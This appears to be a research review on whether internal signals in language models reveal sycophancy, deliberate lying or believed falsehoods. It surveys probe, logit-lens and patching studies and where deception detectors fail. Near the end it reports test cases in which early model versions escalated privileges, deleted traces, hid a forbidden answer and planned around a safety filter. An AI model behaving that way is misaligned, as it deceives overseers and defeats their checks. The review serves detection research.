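| Ordinary updating | It treats the claim as evidence, as it would a claim from any other source | Similar whether or not the claim deserves belief |

Late override and early redirection are competing explanations, because they differ on whether the true answer ever leads. Either could happen whether or not the model registers the user's error. Ordinary updating would explain why the user's claim has any influence, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations.

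### Does the true answer ever lead?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of around 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

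To find where the choice changed, the researchers applied the logit lens to each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took the scores of the four options. They then rescaled them:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The highest-scoring option always gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0, so the measure shows the order of the options better than the size of the lead. Scores of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 give the same results as 10, 11, 12 and 13.

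In the first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer led. Between layers 16 and 19, the user's answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained an opinion, and otherwise the right answer did. The researchers call this an override of learned knowledge. But they also report that the right answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion, so this is not an override in the table's sense, which requires the right answer to have led first.

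They also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Copying from runs without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. They copied activations at layer 32, the model's last, which is too late to show where the change began.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer of the same model and added a useful control. They kept only science questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. Each question had three versions:

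- **Plain.** The question and four options, with no opinion.
- **Opinion.** The same, with a user who names a wrong option.
- **Swapped labels.** No opinion, but the right option and a wrong one exchange letters. A model that answers correctly therefore has to give a different letter.

The model's letter changes in both of the altered versions, but only one of them involves an opinion. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured

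restoration = (Δ after patching − Δ before patching) ÷ (Δ in the plain run − Δ before patching)

where Δ is the score of the plain run's letter minus the score of the new letter. A value of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain answer.

With swapped labels, restoration stayed near 0 up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the model starts to retrieve an answer at layer 17. With an opinion in the prompt, restoration began to rise around layer 12, so by then the last token already contained information from the opinion that would affect the answer. The logit lens could not show this information, and gave all four options a probability of about 25% until layer 16.

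When the researchers replaced the outputs of just four early attention heads with those from the plain run, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% (they had selected only sycophantic cases) to 13.5%. Probes on the strongest early heads could identify the user's answer but were much worse at identifying the right one. The later heads that retrieve answers contained the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run. The model seems to have used the same retrieval process both times but retrieved a different option.

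The early heads probably carry a kind of pointer to the user's answer, which later layers follow. They do not simply copy a letter, since eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. They also seem to carry little of the answer itself. When the researchers moved an early head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original false answer only about a fifth as much as moving a retrieval head's output did.

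Early redirection fits the results for prompts like these better than late override does. Under the logit lens, such a model would look like the invented Model B, where Sydney led throughout, rather than Model A, where Canberra led until near the end. Chen and colleagues found the same order of events in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the opinion signal was spread over more attention heads.

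The study does not show that conflict was *unusually* low, because it did not compare these cases with ones where the model resisted the same kind of opinion. It also used whichever wrong option moved the model most on each question. The right answer might compete more strongly when the user suggests an option that moves the model less.

### "Are you sure?"

A user can also cast doubt on an answer without offering another. Chen and colleagues let the model answer correctly, then had the user write, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer.

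Some of the other heads had opposite effects depending on the kind of pressure. Restoring their earlier outputs helped bring back the original answer when the user only expressed doubt, but not when the user named an alternative. Probes found that several of these heads strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the user had expressed doubt. The researchers infer that the heads identify the answer in order to suppress it.

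Conflict should therefore be easier to find here than when the user names an answer, as long as the method covers the right heads. The logit lens might still miss it, because a head can lower an answer's score even if that answer never ranks first.

This mechanism may matter less in some models. Doubt alone changed 38.6% of the answers that Llama clearly knew, compared with 10.7% for Mistral and 0.8% for Gemma. Gemma therefore had 12 usable examples, too few to analyse its attention heads.

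### A signal that the claim is false

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gave the model messages that each proposed a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and ended with "Am I correct?" Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between right and wrong answers, then repeated the measurement on a different set of facts, using plain statements that the model had to label true or false.

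In all twelve open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the same heads reacted most strongly in both tests. The overlap among the top heads ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The models therefore seem to process a user's mistake partly with the same components they use for any false statement.

Pandey next ablated, or switched off, the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently helped keep this model from agreeing with false claims. But if they had held its only record that a claim was false, its accuracy on the plain statements should have fallen. The information must also exist elsewhere, or the model must have another way of judging statements.

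The effect of silencing the shared heads varied by model. In Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every false claim, it *reduced* agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup pathways. Removing the whole direction that separated wrong claims from right ones worked better in large models, raising agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in its successor, Llama-3.3-70B.

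These results are good evidence that a false-claim signal exists and can affect the reply. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because Pandey ranked the heads using all the false claims, including those the model rejected. Gemma-2-2B rejected most of the false claims. The signal could be strong when the model rejected a claim and weak or absent when it agreed.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare trials in which the model agreed with the user with trials in which it objected. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26 and had shrunk by more than half at the output. Mistral-7B showed a similar peak close to the output, and Llama-3.1-70B showed none. Pandey reads the peak as a sign that models compute the right answer and then override it. However, if the model had first computed the right answer in both groups, the gap should have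 been small in the middle layers and grown towards the end. A large gap in the middle suggests that the groups had already diverged.

There is also evidence that training can change how a model uses the signal without removing it. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained on users' claims recognised plain false statements about as well after this training (AUROC 0.836) as before it (0.844). If the signal is present in both the more and the less sycophantic version, a monitor has to look for the signal combined with agreement with the user. This is a high-conflict alarm of the kind researchers already use. Pandey does not yet consider the probe accurate enough for this use. Its AUROC was 0.83–0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest.

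### Two kinds of comparison

Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's heads probably respond to truth rather than to opinions as such. The difference comes from the prompts each study compared. Pandey's prompts all contained an opinion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the comparison picks out heads that react to error. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that react to being told an answer.

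The tasks also differed. Pandey's models had to judge the user's claim. Chen and colleagues began the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", so the model had to supply an answer and wasn't asked to assess the user's. A model could register the user's error in one part of its computation while the user's opinion steers retrieval in another.

The studies would contradict each other only if they found conflicting results on the same cases. Researchers could test this by running a false-claim probe on the questions where Llama adopted the user's answer. If the probe reacted, the model had registered the error even though the true answer was never the leading one. If it did not, the user's opinion may also have kept the model from registering the error. There is some reason to expect a reaction, because the probes for contradictions between a passage and a model's memory peaked near layer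 14 in Llama3-8B, just after the depth at which opinions begin to affect Llama's answers.

### Agreement without a fact, and agreement in character

A user's opinion on a matter of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, contains no error for the model to register. Pandey found that models used many of the same attention heads for such opinions as for factual errors, but that the heads wrote in almost perpendicular directions in the two cases. A truth probe should therefore read low when a model gives in on a matter of taste, and the low reading would not show whether the model had given in.

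How well a sycophancy detector transfers between facts and opinions depends on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had given in to pushback, using one set of conversations about false claims and another about opinions on which the model had first been neutral. Probes trained on one set and tested on the other worked well in Gemma-3-12B (AUROC 0.87–0.91) but much less well in Llama-3.1-8B (0.61–0.70). The researchers took the activations after the model had finished its reply, so the probes may partly have detected agreement already in the text.

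Similar-looking agreement can also have different internal causes. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) put a Gemma-2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure and gave it personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies distinguished the personas with 57.8% accuracy, whereas probes on the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

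The probes could have achieved perfect separation by detecting traces of the instructions, because each persona came from a different system prompt. In a version without personas, where only the situation suggested a motive, probes at layer 18 were still 96.7% accurate. But probes did not transfer well between the two versions until the researchers corrected for a shift caused by the personas. Although Jain and colleagues did not measure conflict, their results suggest that a normal reading for one kind of agreement may be a poor baseline for another, even if the replies are almost identical.

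### When the model reasons first

Written reasoning gives a model more chances to recover the right answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without pressure, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time when answering directly and 8% when reasoning. When the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", reasoning reduced the rate from 84% to 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as reasoning increased its rate from 8% to 17% for a user's suggestion and from 16% to 25% for a professor's.

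In the three open models, the researchers used the tuned lens at ten points in the reasoning to track the gap between the scores of the suggested answer and the answer the model gives without pressure. Some runs started out leaning towards the suggestion and moved away from it, while others did the reverse. Each group's endpoint was expected, because the researchers had sorted the runs by their final answers. But the initial lean did not determine the final answer, so measuring only at the final answer could miss an earlier conflict.

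The written reasoning is an unreliable guide to these shifts. When reasoning steered a model away from sycophancy, it usually didn't mention the suggestion. Across all the runs, whether or not the model gave in, adding a suggestion to the prompt barely changed the length, grammatical complexity or emotional tone of the reasoning. When the model gave in on a factual question, the most common flaw was reasoning that supported another answer, or none, and then jumped to the suggested one. A careful reader could see that conflict. On questions without a right answer, the model more often listed only the advantages of the favoured side, which leaves no contradiction to find.

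Feng and colleagues describe some of these justifications as deceptive, but their evidence does not show that the models were trying to mislead anyone. A false step in a calculation can also be an ordinary mistake influenced by a suggestion. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

### Sycophancy as updating

A common explanation of sycophancy is that human raters reward agreement, so training teaches models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat users' claims much like any other information in the prompt, but give the claims too much weight.

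Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) were given difficult multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly. In each prompt, a different source endorsed the same wrong option. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The user had slightly more influence than an anonymous third party.

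If a model agrees with a user to win approval, it should agree less when the user won't see its answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases. To check that the models had understood, the researchers asked them who would see the answer and gave them a separate task in which the best choice depended on the audience. The result counts against the idea that models agree strategically when they expect the user to see the answer. Training on human approval could still have left them with a habit of agreeing regardless of the audience.

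Chen and colleagues found some support inside Llama-3.1-8B. They examined the base model, before instruction training, and replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the instruction-trained model. Training more than doubled the average effect of the instruction-trained model's ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, while the heads that retrieve answers barely changed. Training therefore seems to have amplified an existing response to assertions.

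Shapira and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy and useful updating depend on the same weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, whose removal was predicted to reduce sycophancy while preserving other abilities. Setting these weights to zero reduced Llama's rate of giving in to pushback from 84.7% to 48.6%, and its general abilities stayed about the same. But it also made the model less responsive to reliable sources that were correct, even though the researchers had used no examples of outside sources to choose the weights.

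The effect is easiest to see with a worked example. Suppose that Llama gives an answer a 5% probability before someone asserts it. The average shifts that the researchers measured, in log-odds, would change that probability as follows:

| Assertion | Original model | After removing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A user asserts a wrong answer (5.59, then 3.63) | 93% | 66% |
| A reliable source asserts the right answer (6.14, then 2.86) | 96% | 48% |

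In this model, the intervention weakened useful correction more than it weakened sycophancy. In Qwen, the reverse happened: the user's false claims lost 42% of their influence, while correct claims from reliable sources lost 25%. The two behaviours seem to depend partly on the same weights. When the researchers chose weights using only outside sources, about a third matched the original 1,000, whereas repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70–85% overlap.

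The evidence on credibility is somewhat inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that users who called themselves beginners or experts had almost the same influence, with differences of at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and that a third-person expert was less persuasive than a first-person one. Yet when Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of the same models, it was much more responsive to a Stanford professor than to the user. A model may treat a user's description of themselves differently from a report of someone else's view, but the two studies' prompts differed in too many ways to be sure.

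### When to expect low conflict

Low disagreement between layers is most likely when the user names or describes an answer and the model replies immediately, because the user's claim can influence retrieval from the start. If the user only expresses doubt, the model's original answer should be easier to detect. If the user asks the model to check a claim, a truth probe may find a mismatch even when the layers agree. These are predictions, since none of the studies compared internal conflict when a model gave in to pressure with internal conflict when it resisted the same pressure.

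Even if the predictions are right, low conflict would also be normal when a model accepts a good correction. Suppose users dispute 1,000 of a model's answers, 500 of them with good evidence. The model changes its answer in 400 of the cases with good evidence and in 100 of the others. If 80% of the changes in each group show low conflict, an alarm based on low conflict would flag 320 justified changes and 80 sycophantic ones, so four out of five alarms would be false.

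Whether the new answer is correct doesn't separate the two groups either. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the evidence available at the time, because a careless guess can be right and a reliable textbook can be wrong. A monitor therefore needs the evidence the user offered for the claim. It also needs the known answer, which it can often get by asking the question again without the user's opinion. With both, it could identify many sycophantic replies without measuring conflict.

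A better internal signal than low conflict may exist. Baez and colleagues report that Vennemeyer and others found separate directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement and could steer each independently. Such a signal would help most when the model has learned the right answer, and less when it has learned a wrong one, because a justified correction would then also contradict what it learned.

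Shapira and colleagues found that when a user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed that answer nearly as often as when the tool had actually returned it. To avoid the same mistake, a monitor would have to check the record of tool calls rather than rely on the user's report.

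## Deception by a model that knows the truth

A deceptive model represents the truth, so an accurate truth probe would disagree with every lie it told. But lying may not involve more internal conflict than honesty, because a model could represent Canberra as Australia's capital without being at all inclined to answer "Canberra". Studies of people suggest that lying should involve more conflict. A liar has to recall the truth and hold it back, and people usually take longer to lie than to answer honestly. But a model with enough practice at lying might not have to suppress the true answer.

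### When a probe contradicts the answer

A probe can contradict a model's answer for reasons other than lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave GPT2-XL and GPT-J questions with two possible answers and compared each model's preferred answer with that of a probe on its final layer. In one example, a model gave a 70% probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". The researchers sorted such disagreements into three types:

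- **Confabulation.** The model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception".** The model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- **Heterogeneity.** The model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

They kept the quotation marks because a lie requires more than a confident mismatch. Human deception also involves an idea of what the listener believes, which they did not think these models had.

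Most disagreements between the model and the probe occurred where either was uncertain. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, produced many cases of "deception". GPT-J's answers to CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. GPT-J may therefore simply have handled the question format badly, and the researchers thought a better prompt could have changed the results substantially.

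The probe also missed some of what the model knew. On science questions, a weighted average of GPT-J's answers and the probe's was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone, so GPT-J's answers contained some correct information that the probe's did not.

### A knowing liar and a naive one

To study lying, researchers need to separate it from simply being wrong. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this with GPT-2 and three conditions:

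1. **Honest.** Nyoma trained a model to answer simple questions correctly, but to answer them wrongly whenever a trigger word came first. In this condition there is no trigger, and the model answers correctly.
2. **Deceptive.** The same model sees the trigger and gives the wrong answer, although it can give the right one.
3. **Naive liar.** A separate model, trained only on the wrong answers, gives them without a trigger.

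The deceptive model and the naive liar give the same wrong answers, so wrongness alone can't explain a difference between them.

Nyoma's main measure was residual rank. At each layer, the vectors for all the tokens form a matrix with one row per token. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, show how much of its content lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) ÷ (sum of all the singular values)

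averaged over the layers. The result is 0 if eight directions capture everything, and it rises as the activity spreads over more of them. Nyoma interprets a high value as a sign of competing structure.

| Condition | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Deceptive | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | 0.077 | 0.078 |

If residual rank measures conflict, the knowing lies showed about twice as much of it as the honest answers. The model trained only on falsehoods looked like an honest model on this measure, presumably because it had no true answer to compete with the false one. An alarm for low conflict would therefore rate the knowing lies as the safest answers and fail to distinguish the model trained only on falsehoods from the honest one.

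A second measure gave a similar result. Nyoma used the logit lens to count how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers of GPT-2 small. The count was usually higher for knowing lies than for honest answers (AUROC 0.92) or the naive liar's answers (AUROC 0.97).

The paper says that residual rank increased from honest to naive liar to deceptive in both models, but in its figures for GPT-2 medium, the naive liar scored slightly lower than the honest model. This suggests that the tiny gap between those two is noise, and it doesn't affect the main comparison.

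### Could the trigger explain the difference?

The trigger makes the deceptive prompt longer, and residual rank depends on length. A matrix with n rows, one per token, has at most n nonzero singular values, so a short prompt has few beyond the first eight. If all the singular values were equal, residual rank would be 1 − 8 ÷ n, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.33 for 12. Real singular values are far from equal, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. A few extra tokens could raise residual rank without any lie, which would fit the finding that the two conditions without a trigger looked alike.

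Nyoma ran a length control on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which lied because a role-play prompt told it to. Padding the honest prompts with repeated copies of "Note:" to match the length of the lie prompts raised their residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179. The lies averaged 0.238 and scored higher on all 20 facts, so the padding closed about a quarter of the gap. But one repeated word is a weak control because it adds rows that resemble each other, while real instructions contain many different words. A better control would be an equally long role-play prompt that asked for the truth.

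Another experiment comes closer to this. Nyoma told Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini to win a game by making the user believe something false, and let them invent the lie. A comparison prompt of similar length asked them to help a teammate by answering truthfully. The lie had a higher residual rank than the matching truth in all 24 cases for Qwen and all 11 for Phi-3. Telling the models to hide the lie didn't lower its rank. This is the paper's best evidence that lying on request differs from honesty, although the two prompts still described different tasks.

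The paper also reports probes that seem to generalise very well, but their training prompts had a similar flaw. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from truths about science and history. However, all the lie prompts shared one role-play template, and the honest prompts were short, direct questions. When both the type of prompt and the model family changed between training and testing, the average AUROC was 0.821. Some transfers were fragile even with the same template. One probe's AUROC on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 when Nyoma padded the honest prompts.

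None of this shows that the true answer was competing with the lie. In the GPT-2 models, the logit lens recovered the truth from the middle layers for only 5–15% of lies. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the average difference between lies and honest answers to the activations didn't produce a coherent lie in any of eight tests, and subtracting it never restored the truth. A high residual rank could instead reflect the extra work of following a trigger or playing a role. The results may not hold in larger models, since those tested had at most 7 billion parameters.

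### What changes when a model is told to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where an instruction to deceive takes effect. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false, using system prompts that described it as an honest assistant, a dishonest one, or just an assistant. They compared the model's average sparse autoencoder features under each prompt. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while the dishonest prompt produced very different ones, especially between layers 10 and 16.

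The researchers conclude that the model keeps its factual knowledge intact and that later layers reverse the answer. Their main evidence is that probes could predict the model's answer under all three instructions. But when a model obeys an instruction to lie, it answers "True" to false statements and "False" to true ones. A probe could therefore predict its answers equally well from a representation of the truth or of the planned lie. The researchers didn't intervene on the activations to find out which one the probes used. Some of the shift may also just reflect the word "dishonest" in the prompt.

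In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did intervene, using the same model and prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the start of its reply. At these tokens, before the reply began, the logit lens showed candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". When the researchers switched off the feed-forward blocks at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers, the model often told the truth. Truthful answers didn't depend on these tokens in the same way.

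The researchers also searched for the attention heads that mattered most for lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its rate of false answers to about the level seen without an instruction to lie. Lying on instruction therefore seems to need extra processing, and the model defaults to the truth when that processing fails.

This extra processing could raise a measure of disagreement between layers, but the truth might not be one of the competing answers. In the example about Australia, both candidates that the researchers highlight are false. The truth may be easier to find in earlier layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports that attention in layers 45 to 75 of its model was mostly responsible for writing the stated answer, and suggests looking for the truth before layer 40.

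Evidence from written reasoning is similarly mixed. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer 210 multiple-choice questions truthfully, falsely, or without regard to whether the answer was true, and counted the tokens each model wrote while reasoning.

| Model | Truth compared with lying | Indifference compared with lying |
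|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10% fewer tokens | No clear difference |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% fewer tokens | No clear difference |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68% fewer tokens | 29% more tokens |

The researchers had expected indifferent answers to need the least reasoning, since a model that is indifferent to the truth doesn't need to suppress it. The result suggests that suppressing the truth isn't the whole reason lies took longer. The models also used tokens to work out what their role required, and the indifferent role came with a contradictory instruction to think carefully. The length of the reasoning also doesn't show how much a model wavered between answers. In one lie, GPT-OSS first identified the correct option, then ruled it out and picked another.

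### Probes trained to detect deception

Deception probes are now a common way to look for lies inside a model. The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They gave a model the same factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions, and trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations. They then averaged the probe's score over each response and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. An alarm for low conflict would work differently, because it would respond to a missing signal rather than to one that is present in lies.

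The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When the models were prompted to lie about trivia they knew, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match. When asked, it denied knowing the user's gender, although it had written in its private reasoning that it knew.

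The next table compares three of the detectors on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted, then trained | AUROC: prompted, then trained |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| A probe read when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
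| A classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for both probes, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the models. A separate model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But that method had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

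Better probes may recover much of the lost accuracy. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that are "highly effective" in the same setting, and argues that different forms of deception need more flexible probes and more varied training data. The poor results in *Did you lie?* may therefore be due more to those particular detectors than to a lack of information in the models' activations.

A probe can also do well by detecting the wording of a lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined hazardous questions where the typical lie is to deny knowing the answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did this in 125 of its 139 lies. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without looking inside the model, detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

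To remove this clue, the researchers compared lies and honest answers that all used the sentence "I do not know the answer." They also built a detector for denials of knowledge, using 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and took the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

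Of these detectors, this one comes closest to measuring a conflict between what a model knows and what it says. In the models where it worked, the same sentence produced different activations when it was false than when it was true, so calm wording did not rule out an internal difference. However, the denials followed different questions, and the topic could explain some of the difference.

Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss most lies if it has to avoid false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, each of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared missed more than half of the lies in every model. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by AI agents, but the probe caught only 18.9% of cases when it flagged 1% of neutral turns. That probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by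 Gemini, so it could detect deception that was evident from the text, but not conflict inside the model that wrote it.

### Concealment behind an innocent explanation

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes two cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule while coding and then covered it up. The company has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

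In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a comment, the model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which was plausible. But as the model ran the clean-up, a sparse autoencoder feature for strategic manipulation was active, and a tool that describes activations in words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions had also been active when the model wrote the line that launched the exploit.

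The model gave the innocent explanation only in the comment. While planning, it had called its approach "sneaky", so someone who read everything it wrote would have had reason to be suspicious.

The deception was even more open in the other case. Researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model saw the answer by accident after writing a search that was too broad. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without saying where it came from. It widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, writing that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight", and features for avoiding suspicion became active as it chose the interval.

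Concealment features can also be active when a model doesn't seem to think it is doing anything wrong. In a third session, a safety filter stopped an early version from putting a dangerous setting in a script. The model planned a way around the filter and described it in a comment that didn't mention concealment. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote, but verbal descriptions of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features indicated that the model was bypassing a check, not that it thought this was wrong.

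In the cover-ups, the model represented its actions as concealment, so a monitor looking for concealment would have had something to detect. That doesn't show internal conflict, because the model may have given no support to any other action. Anthropic doesn't report whether an honest alternative, such as admitting to having seen the answer, was also active.

### Does lying get easier with practice?

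In most of these experiments, researchers told a model to lie, which may require processing that a model trained to lie can avoid. Training could link a situation directly to a false answer, so that the model no longer has to recall the truth, reject it and choose a replacement. The extra processing that Huan and colleagues found might then disappear.

*Rift* offers some evidence against this, because its GPT-2 models learned through training to lie and still had a high residual rank. But those results are the most vulnerable to prompt length effects. Nyoma leaves open whether a model trained to minimise its residual rank could avoid detection.

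Cooney and colleagues provide opposing evidence. They gave ordinary Qwen models a prompt describing the secret about the user's gender, so the models told the same kind of lie without special training. The probe read at the "did you lie?" question had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted lies, compared with a median of 0.65 on trained lies of all kinds. This suggests that training weakened or changed the signal the probe relied on. The 2025 probe did badly even on the prompted version, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of practice.

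Training also changes what models say about their own answers. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. Three open models prompted to give false answers reported, on average, a probability between 0.05 and 0.12 that those answers were correct. Telling the models to sound as certain as possible raised their defence scores but hardly changed this probability. For example, on one set of scenarios, Qwen3-32B's defence score rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while the probability went from 0.07 to 0.05. A model can therefore sound confident while clearly indicating that it doubts its answer.

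Some models trained to respond to a trigger showed no such doubt. They answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained a female name, in which case they tended to give the wrong answer. Versions of Gemma and Qwen rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct. In the Qwen version, neither these ratings nor the token probabilities distinguished false answers from true ones much better than chance.

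This might be practised deception without conflict, or it might not be deception at all. Asad and colleagues say that the models behaved as though they believed the false answers. The trigger may have changed what the models treated as true, instead of making them hide something. The study also relied on the models' own reports, and a model trained to lie might lie about its confidence too. Similar doubts about what a trained model believes affect many tests of lie detectors.

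The study also suggests that a model can recognise deception without registering it as it writes. After Asad and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to choose unethical options, it could still identify deceptive responses when asked. Probes detected this recognition in its activations with an AUROC of 0.92–0.96. But the researchers found no evidence that the signal was active while the model was writing its response, although their probes may have missed it.

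Even if practice removes the extra effort of lying, a practised lie would only look like an honest answer. Lies might show *less* conflict than honest answers when honesty is harder, for example when admitting a mistake means overcoming a strong incentive to deny it. Asad and colleagues compared deceptive and non-deceptive answers to scenarios that put models under pressure, and Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash reported less belief in the deceptive ones. Al Zami and colleagues compared lies with honest denials in their set of hazardous questions. But neither study measured how strongly a true answer competed with the false one.

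Researchers could test whether lying becomes easier for a model with practice by training it with two triggers of equal length, one for lying and one for telling the truth. At several points during training, they could measure disagreement between layers under each trigger and check that the model still answered correctly without a trigger. If lying became easier, the gap in disagreement between the two triggers would shrink even though the model still knew the truth.

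## False statements the model has come to believe

Training might lead a model to believe a falsehood, not just to tell it easily. Asked for the capital of Australia, such a model would say "Sydney" with no active representation of "Canberra" to suppress. This is the worst case for anyone looking for signs of conflict, because the model could show as little conflict when it is wrong as when it is right.

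### What counts as a belief

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they define belief by tests. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use three:

- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, not only when someone asks about it.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the claim when it thinks for longer or when someone argues against it.
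- **Internal resemblance.** The model's activations for the claim look like its activations for true statements that it learned in ordinary training.

A model can pass one test of whether it believes a statement and fail another. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes models as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs.

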